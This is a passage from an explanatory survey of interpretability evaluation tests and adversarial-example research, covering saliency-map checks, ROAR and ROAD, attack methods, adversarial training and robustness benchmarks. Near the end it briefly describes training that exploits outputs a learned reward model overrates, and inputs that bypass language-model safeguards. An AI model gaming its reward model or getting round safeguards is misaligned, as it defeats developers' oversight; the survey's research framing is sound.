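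Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomized the autoencoder. They started the decoder's directions at random and kept each one at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction (1 means the same direction). The labels scored 0.87, against 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder, and edits to the model's factual answers scored 0.73, against 0.72. A similarity of 0.8 lets a direction turn by about 37 degrees, so this control is not fully random. With completely frozen directions, the editing score fell to about 0.6.

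Their other experiment is harder to dismiss because they knew the true features. They built artificial activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 features, some common but most rare. Four types of autoencoder each accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. Three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, nearly all of them common, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent.

### Shifting the input

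The other two controls concern saliency maps, which show how important each pixel is to a model's output. The simplest kind shows the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel. Another multiplies that gradient by the pixel's value to estimate the pixel's contribution.

In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) added a constant m to every input and cancelled its effect by subtracting w × m from the bias of each first-layer unit, where w is the unit's weight. Every unit therefore has the same activation as before, and the network gives the same answer for every image.

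A single unit with weight 2, bias 0 and input 3 outputs 2 × 3 + 0 = 6. After a shift of 1, the input is 4 and the bias is −2, so the output is still 2 × 4 − 2 = 6. The gradient is 2 in both cases, but gradient times input rises from 2 × 3 = 6 to 2 × 4 = 8. The bias of −2 cancels the extra 2 in the output, but the map leaves out the bias.

The team argued that a reliable method should give the same map before and after. They tested this on a network for MNIST digits, with pixel values running from 0 to 1 in one version and from −1 to 0 in the other. They also tried adding a checkerboard pattern to every image:

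| Method | Same number added everywhere | Checkerboard added |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, Guided Backprop, PatternNet | Same map | Same map |
| Gradient times input | Different map | Different map |
| Integrated gradients, all-zero reference | Different map | Different map |
| Integrated gradients, black reference | Same map | Different map |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Different map | Different map |
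| PatternAttribution | Same map | Same map |

The methods in the top row depend only on the weights and on which units are active, and neither changes. Integrated gradients compares the image with a reference image. It averages the gradient along the path from one to the other and multiplies the average by the difference between them. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the output score among the units of each earlier layer in turn, until it reaches the pixels. PatternAttribution works similarly but estimates ordinary variation from the data, which cancels any constant shift. Kindermans, Erhan and several of their coauthors had also invented PatternNet and PatternAttribution. SmoothGrad averages the maps that another method produces for many noisy copies of an image, and it got the same result as that method.

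To show how misleading a map could become, the researchers started with a drawing of a cat and worked out a shift that would make the cat appear in the map. They limited the shift so that the digit stayed visible. Gradient times input, integrated gradients with either reference, and layer-wise relevance propagation all then produced a cat as the explanation for a digit.

A defender of integrated gradients could reply that the reference should shift with the data. In the example above, moving the reference from 0 to 1 gives 2 × (4 − 1) = 6, the original answer. The black reference passed because the team defined black as the lowest pixel value in the data, which shifts when every pixel shifts by the same amount. It failed on the checkerboard because a single value cannot match a shift that varies from pixel to pixel.

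A reference shifted by the same checkerboard would pass again, so the reply is algebraically correct. But choosing that reference requires knowing the shift, and someone given a finished network has no obvious way to tell which reference is right. Different references give visibly different maps. The experiment therefore shows that a map from integrated gradients depends on a choice that the network's outputs don't determine, though it doesn't prove that the map is wrong. The researchers added that a person would notice a cat in a digit, but might miss the same kind of distortion in audio or text.

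### Removing pixels and retraining

A method can pass the shift test and still highlight the wrong pixels; even a blank map would pass. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) proposed the ROAR benchmark in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* to test whether the highlighted pixels matter.

The procedure uses a saliency method to rank the pixels in every training and test image by their importance to a trained network, then replaces the top share, say 90 per cent, with the average colour. It then trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. The further accuracy falls, the more useful information the method found. The key baseline is a network trained on images that lost the same share of pixels at random.

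Earlier tests skipped the retraining and gave the altered images to the original network. But a network that has never seen pictures full of grey holes may fail because of the holes themselves, rather than the loss of information. With 90 per cent of pixels removed at random, the original ImageNet network's accuracy dropped from 76.68 to 0.5 per cent. A retrained network reached 63.53 per cent, so most of the information remained in the images.

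The team also checked the idea on artificial data with 16 inputs, of which only 4 carried information. They ranked the inputs in the worst possible order, with the useless ones first, and removed them in that order. Without retraining, accuracy began to fall early, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it held steady until all 12 useless inputs were gone.

The main experiments used a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, on Birdsnap (species of birds) and on Food 101 (dishes). The team trained five networks for each combination of method and share removed. Accuracy with 90 per cent of pixels removed was as follows, in per cent, and a lower figure is better for the method:

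| How the pixels were ranked | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 63.53 | 38.12 | 68.37 |
| Edge filter | 65.94 | 44.33 | 69.58 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 56.08 | 78.36 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20 | 60.30 | 80.87 |
| Guided Backprop | 70.38 | 59.76 | 75.69 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, on gradients | 11.09 | 12.40 | 8.34 |
| VarGrad, on gradients | 10.41 | 9.23 | 15.69 |

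The three basic methods did worse than random removal, and worse than a filter that finds edges without using the network. The team wrote that this held whatever share of pixels was removed, but in its own figures Guided Backprop slightly beat random removal on all three data sets when only 10 per cent of pixels were removed. Gradients and Guided Backprop had both passed the shift test.

SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad all start from maps for 15 noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad averages the maps, and on gradients it did worse than a single map. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the values before averaging, and VarGrad takes their variance. If a pixel scores 3 in one copy and −3 in another, the plain average is 0, but the average of the squares is 9. However, squaring a single map made the basic methods only slightly better than random removal, so the sign of the values accounts for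 little of these two methods' gain. The researchers could not explain the rest, but they noticed that the two successful methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered across the image.

### What ROAR measures

ROAR tests a map of one network by training another. If the first network recognizes cows by the grass around them, a correct map highlights the grass. A new network trained on images without the grass learns to recognize the cow itself, so accuracy barely drops and the correct map gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that the two networks differ and that duplicated information can make a good ranking of pixels score badly. They therefore removed pixels in several stages, expecting accuracy to drop sharply once the last copy of the information was gone. A large drop is good evidence that the removed pixels held information about the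 label, but a small drop is ambiguous.

The removed area can also reveal the answer. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) gave the example of a network that reports whether an object is on the left or the right. Removing the pixels that a good map highlights removes the object, but the retrained network can still get the answer from the position of the hole. The team also trained a classifier on only the shapes of the areas removed from images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with no pixel values. For one attribution method, it reached almost 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 85 per cent for a classifier given the full images.

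They expressed the problem in terms of mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reveals about B. With C for the class, M for the shape of the removed area and x′ for the altered image,

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C given M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C given x′)

The left side governs the accuracy that ROAR measures. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which is what ROAR ought to measure. The second is the information in the shape of the holes, and the third is the part of that information that the altered image does not reveal. When the holes are a flat colour, their shape is visible, so the third term is zero and the whole second term counts against the method.

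Their alternative, ROAD ("RemOve And Debias"), fills each hole with a weighted average of the neighbouring pixels plus a little noise, which makes the hole's shape hard to detect. The filled pictures are also ordinary enough that the model doesn't need retraining, so the evaluation took about 1 per cent of the time. ROAD's rankings were more consistent too. Methods should rank in a similar order whether the most important or the least important pixels are removed first. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.01 with flat colour and retraining, 0.61 with ROAD's filling and retraining, and 0.58 with ROAD's filling alone.

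ROAD results still depend on how the removed pixels are grouped. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) removed half of each image in a set of bird photographs in two ways, neither of which used information from the network. Accuracy after retraining was 71 per cent when they removed scattered pixels and 28 per cent when they removed a single rectangle. They then blurred saliency maps, which merges scattered pixels into patches. Blurring cannot add information about the network, yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78.

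They also proved that a map with no information about the network can score better on this test than one that shows what the network relies on. Suppose an image has two pixels and the label equals the first. If a map marks whichever pixel the network relies on, removing the marked pixel will sometimes remove the second and leave the answer in the image. If a fixed map always marks the first pixel, removing it takes away the answer every time.

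These findings weaken the most striking ROAR results. Some of the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad may come from removing solid areas, and some of the failure of the basic methods may come from scattered removal or from shapes that reveal the label. The basic methods' poor results have some independent support, though from the same kind of test. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a ROAR experiment on CIFAR-10 in which removing the pixels chosen by integrated gradients or Guided Backprop did not reduce accuracy until 70 per cent of the image's pixels were gone. Smoothing improved another method's score in the same experiment. Song and colleagues still consider ROAR usable, but advise against ranking methods by it alone and recommend reporting how blurry each map is.

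Researchers now tend to combine several measures. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) uses ROAD, tests that insert or delete pixels without retraining, and checks of whether the map falls on the object in the picture. Those checks avoid the problem of holes left by deleted pixels, but they assume that the network relies on the object, which isn't true of the network that recognizes cows by grass.

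Another approach is to build a network in which the cause of an answer is known in advance. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) trains a network to give a chosen answer whenever a planted pattern appears, so a correct map of that answer has to highlight the pattern. This provides a known right answer, which ROAR lacked, though success with a planted pattern may not carry over to the subtler cues that networks learn by themselves.

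## Adversarial examples and the robustness research that followed

In the second half of the 2013 paper, Szegedy and colleagues report that for every network they studied and every image they tried, they could find an almost invisible change that produced a wrong answer. They called the altered images adversarial examples. The result is surprising because such a change doesn't alter what the image shows, so it seems natural to expect a network that classifies new photographs well to give the same answer.

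### Searching for the smallest change

Write x for an image with pixel values between 0 and 1, f(x) for the label the network gives it, and l for a wrong label chosen in advance. The team wanted

the smallest r for which f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r still between 0 and 1

Solving this exactly is hard for a deep network, so they approximated it by minimizing

c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l)

The loss is low when the network confidently assigns label l, and c sets the weight of the penalty for changing the image. The team searched for a value of c at which the network assigned label l.

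Like activation maximization, this method follows a gradient with respect to the pixels, but it starts from a real image instead of noise, and the first term keeps the result close to that image.

The team measured distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel. They altered photographs so that AlexNet labelled them all "ostrich", and the average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. On MNIST, a distortion of about 0.06 reduced the accuracy of a network with two hidden layers to 0 per cent. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, about 16 times larger, made the digits hardly readable but left accuracy at 51 per cent, so the direction of a change matters far more than its size.

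Classifiers with no hidden layers were vulnerable too. A very heavy penalty on large weights raised the distortion needed to fool one from 0.062 to 0.14, but it also raised the classifier's test error from 7.4 to 20 per cent. Later researchers repeatedly found this trade-off between robustness and accuracy.

### Transfer between networks

An adversarial example might have exploited an accident of one network's training. To check, the team split the MNIST training set into two halves and trained networks on each. They then altered test digits to defeat one network and gave the results to others. The error rates for examples made against one of the networks were as follows, in per cent:

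| Change to the digits | Same half of the data, different layer sizes | Other half of the data, same layer sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, about 0.06 | 26.2 | 5.9 |
| Random noise, 0.06 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Adversarial, enlarged to 0.1 | 98 | 43 |
| Random noise, 0.1 | 2.8 | 2.7 |

The smallest adversarial changes transferred weakly to a network trained on separate data. That network already misclassified 2.1 per cent of unaltered test digits, and the changes raised its error by less than four percentage points. Enlarging the same changes made them far more effective. At the larger size, error for the other pairs of networks trained on separate data ranged from 22 to 50 per cent. These networks were all small and non-convolutional, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples are specific to one set of weights.

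### How much a network can amplify a change

The researchers also calculated how much each layer of AlexNet could magnify a change in its input. A layer's Lipschitz constant is the smallest number Lₖ for which

‖φₖ(x) − φₖ(x + r)‖ ≤ Lₖ‖r‖ for every x and r

where φₖ is the function that the layer computes. Multiplying upper bounds on these constants gives a bound for the whole network. The eight bounds they listed for AlexNet run from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 790,000.

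The output could therefore change by up to 790,000 times the size of the input change, but only if the worst direction for each layer lined up with the worst direction for the next. The team noted that large bounds allow for instability but don't prove it, while small bounds would guarantee that no adversarial examples exist within some distance. Shalizi found the analysis unpersuasive as an explanation because a Lipschitz constant describes the whole input space, not the neighbourhood of a given image. The team also acknowledged that the calculation doesn't explain why adversarial examples should transfer.

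### Earlier attacks on classifiers

Researchers had been attacking classifiers for years before the 2013 paper. In 2004 Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues analysed spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary who alters messages to get past it. Earlier in 2013, Battista Biggio and colleagues published gradient-based attacks on classifiers, including a small neural network. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the field back to this work on the security of simpler learning algorithms and connects it with later work on deep networks. Szegedy's team added evidence that leading image networks failed under changes people could barely see, and that the same changes could defeat separately trained networks.

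### Why do adversarial examples exist?

Szegedy and colleagues raised the possibility that adversarial inputs are extremely rare, so a test set almost never contains one, but lie close to nearly every image, much as there is a rational number close to every real number.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed adversarial examples to networks behaving too much like linear functions, rather than to finely scattered pockets. For example, a unit might have 784 inputs, one for each pixel of a digit, and weights that are all either 0.1 or −0.1. Raising every pixel with a positive weight by 0.25 and lowering the rest by 0.25 increases the unit's sum by 784 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 19.6. If the signs of the changes are random, most of the effects cancel and the sum typically moves by only about 0.7. In general, the first effect grows with the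 number of inputs and the second with its square root, so tiny changes to a large image can add up to a large effect.

If this is right, one step should be enough to find an adversarial example:

x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x)

With ε = 0.25, this perturbation made one MNIST network misclassify 89.4 per cent of test digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent. When the researchers moved an image steadily in the direction of such a perturbation, the wrong answers covered a continuous stretch, which is strong evidence that adversarial examples do not lie in isolated pockets. They proposed that adversarial examples transfer between networks because different networks learn similar weights. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both got an adversarial digit wrong, they gave the same wrong label 84.6 per cent of the time. The researchers acknowledged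 that linearity did not explain every shared mistake.

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2017) emphasizes networks' uncertainty. For many images, a network's two highest scores are so close that a small change to the image can swap them. Error grew roughly in proportion to the size of small changes in linear models, deep networks and even networks trained on randomly shuffled labels. This explains well why a network switches to its second-choice label, but less well why a photograph of almost anything can be altered so that the network labels it an ostrich.

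In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that networks come to depend on patterns people cannot see because those patterns are useful for classification. In a task with two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, they called a feature f useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, meaning that f tends to indicate the right class. A feature is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an adversary has made the worst permitted change to each image. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network will use features that are predictive but fragile.

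To test this, the team altered each CIFAR-10 image slightly so that a standard network gave it a different label, then relabelled the image to match. To a person, the new labels would look wrong. Yet a fresh network trained on these images reached 63.3 per cent accuracy on ordinary, correctly labelled test images when the new labels were random. When every class had one fixed replacement label, so that the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer, accuracy was still 43.7 per cent. Guessing would give 10 per cent. In the second training set, only the tiny changes contained information that could help the network label the test images correctly.

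This experiment suggests a simple explanation for transfer, which is that networks trained on similar data will find similar fragile features. Adversarial examples transferred most often to the network designs that learned most from the relabelled images. The explanation does not cover every case. Ilyas and colleagues noted that Preetum Nakkiran had built adversarial examples that did not transfer and from which a network could learn nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", blind spots in one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects on different grounds, arguing that if the features are as useful as natural ones, they should also be enough to learn good general representations of images.

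Superposition may explain this fragility. If many features share overlapping directions, an attacker can activate many of them slightly, and the small overlaps add up to a large false reading for the target feature. *Toy Models of Superposition* contains an early version of this idea but leaves open how much it explains in practice. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), Gorton and Lewis trained toy networks to store up to 100 features in 20 units. Networks that packed more features into each dimension were generally more vulnerable, and training them to resist attacks reduced the packing. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also links vulnerability to this kind of interference.

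In real image networks, researchers have measured how superposition differs with robustness, but nobody can yet adjust superposition directly and see whether robustness follows. Gorton and Lewis found that sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of robust ResNet-18 networks more accurately than those of ordinary ones, which they took as a sign of less superposition. In the last group of layers, strong attacks also activated 2.8 times as many autoencoder features as clean images did. However, Korznikov's test on artificial data showed that reconstruction is only a rough guide to a network's features.

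*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) proposes a newer, geometric explanation. It studies the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with over 90 per cent confidence. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, samples from this set varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while real photographs of a class varied in about 10 to 20, depending on the measure. A set that spreads through nearly all of image space will pass close to any picture. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets were more robust. Each sample began as random noise and stopped changing once the network was confident, so some of the measured spread may come from the noise. The comparison between networks is more informative, though it is a correlation.

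These accounts mostly fit together. Linearity explains how small changes accumulate, fragile features explain why training leaves networks sensitive to those changes, and superposition may explain how that sensitivity arises inside a layer. The original proposal about pockets has held up least well. Gorton and Lewis wrote in 2025 that no explanation was widely accepted.

### Training networks to resist attack

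Szegedy and colleagues had already tried mixing adversarial examples into the training data. A small MNIST network trained this way had a test error below 1.2 per cent, compared with 1.6 per cent for weight penalties alone and about 1.3 per cent with dropout, which switches off random units during training. The method improved accuracy only when they also generated adversarial changes to the activations of hidden layers. They wanted better accuracy on ordinary digits and did not report whether the network had become harder to attack.

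The one-step method reduced the computation needed to train networks on adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to cut a network's error on one-step adversarial examples from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped. But the test used the same kind of attack as the training, and a more thorough search might still find examples that fooled the network.

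Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, therefore stated the goal as a contest between two searches:

choose the weights that minimize the average, over training images, of the highest loss that any permitted change can cause

Each pixel may usually change by at most ε. For each batch of images, an inner search alters the pixels in several small steps that increase the loss, and any change larger than ε is reduced to ε. The training program then updates the weights using the altered images instead of the originals. A theorem by John Danskin justifies this update for smooth functions, provided that the inner search has found the allowed change with the highest loss. In practice, the search finds a change with a high loss, but not necessarily the highest, and the extra steps make training much slower.

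Many other defences seemed to work until researchers tested them with stronger attacks. Robust accuracy is the share of images that a network still classifies correctly under attack, so a weak attack makes it look too high. Some defences merely disrupted the gradient that the attack followed. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) counted 18 defences that later studies had found to be less robust than reported. They also warned that if a defence appears to do better against an attacker who knows everything about the network than against one who knows little, the first attacker has probably missed adversarial examples, since a well-informed attacker can always use the other's methods.

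### Guarantees and benchmark results

A certified defence proves robustness instead of testing it with attacks, and the Lipschitz bound can supply the proof. If the correct label's score exceeds the next highest by m, and L bounds the whole network, no change shorter than m / (√2 · L) can alter the answer. With a lead of 10 and AlexNet's bound of 790,000, this guarantees safety only for changes of length up to about 0.000009, which is too small to be useful. Designers of certified networks therefore keep the bounds small from the start. *LipShiFT* (2025) applies the approach to a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, but its results were behind those of the best certified convolutional models. Another approach, randomized smoothing, has the network classify many noisy copies of an image and derives a guarantee from how often the most common label appears.

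Most comparisons still rely on attacks. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attack methods. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, set its results beside those of ordinary models. The most robust model for each data set compares as follows, with accuracy in per cent:

| Data set | Largest change per pixel | Robust model, unaltered images | Robust model, under attack | Best ordinary model, unaltered images |
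|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6 | 75.28 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.13 | 44.78 | 96.08 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.80 | 62.12 | 91.0 |

All three robust models and the newest leaderboard entry that Bunzel found date from 2024, so the best scores on these tests did not change in 2025 or the first half of 2026. Part of the gap in ordinary accuracy comes from comparing different designs. When Bunzel matched each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design, the average gap was still 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

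The progress is still real. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that nearly all models without robust training fall below 10 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack. It also cites criticism that AutoAttack's changes are easy to detect and that the results depend on image resolution.

### From a puzzle about generalization to a safety problem

The 2013 paper's authors were puzzled that networks could generalize so well and still fail on inputs that look the same as ordinary ones. The paper does not discuss attackers or the safety of AI systems, but safety researchers later treated the finding as a clear example of a system that passes its tests and then fails when something searches for its weaknesses. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a 2021 research agenda by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, lists robustness as one of its main problem areas and includes adversarial attacks under it.

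The concern goes beyond hostile users. Gilmer and colleagues described adversarial robustness as an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being useful once people optimize for it. Developers often train an AI system to get high scores from a learned model that rates its outputs. That training can find outputs that the model overrates, much as a gradient search finds pictures that a classifier mislabels. Salvatore and colleagues call adversarial examples a "prototypical warmup problem" for alignment. They reason that if a decade of work has not made image classifiers behave well on all possible images, getting AI systems to respect human intentions on all possible inputs may be even harder.

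Language models have the same general weakness, and people can still construct inputs that bypass their safeguards. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) examines the partial defence of giving a model more computation while it works out its answer. This is less effective against attacks made through images, but the experiments suggest it could help more in models whose image processing is already robust.

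Gilmer and colleagues, including Ian Goodfellow from the 2013 team, objected to how most defence research framed the threat. This research typically assumes that the attacker is given a random image and can change it only slightly, but the group could not find a real system whose attackers face that limit. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over. Spammers design their images from scratch, and people who stream a boxing match illegally can crop the picture as much as their viewers will tolerate. The mathematical limit is also a poor measure of what people notice, because shifting a whole image by one pixel is barely visible but counts as a large change.

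Gilmer and colleagues criticized papers that claimed to improve security, but accepted other reasons to study small changes, such as understanding generalization. A defender of the standard test can argue that it sets a minimum requirement for security, because an attacker with more freedom can still make small changes. A network that fails against them is not secure against anyone with the access and skill to find them. But Gilmer and colleagues doubted that a car would be safer with a sign detector that resisted tiny changes and made more mistakes on ordinary signs.

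Adversarially robust networks do not necessarily classify images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers matched people's choices about half the time on images designed to make it disagree with another. The average had to be close to half, because when two classifiers disagree, only one can match a given person. A fairer test used 17 other robust models that played no part in making the images. They agreed with individual participants 67.3 per cent of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3 per cent of the time.
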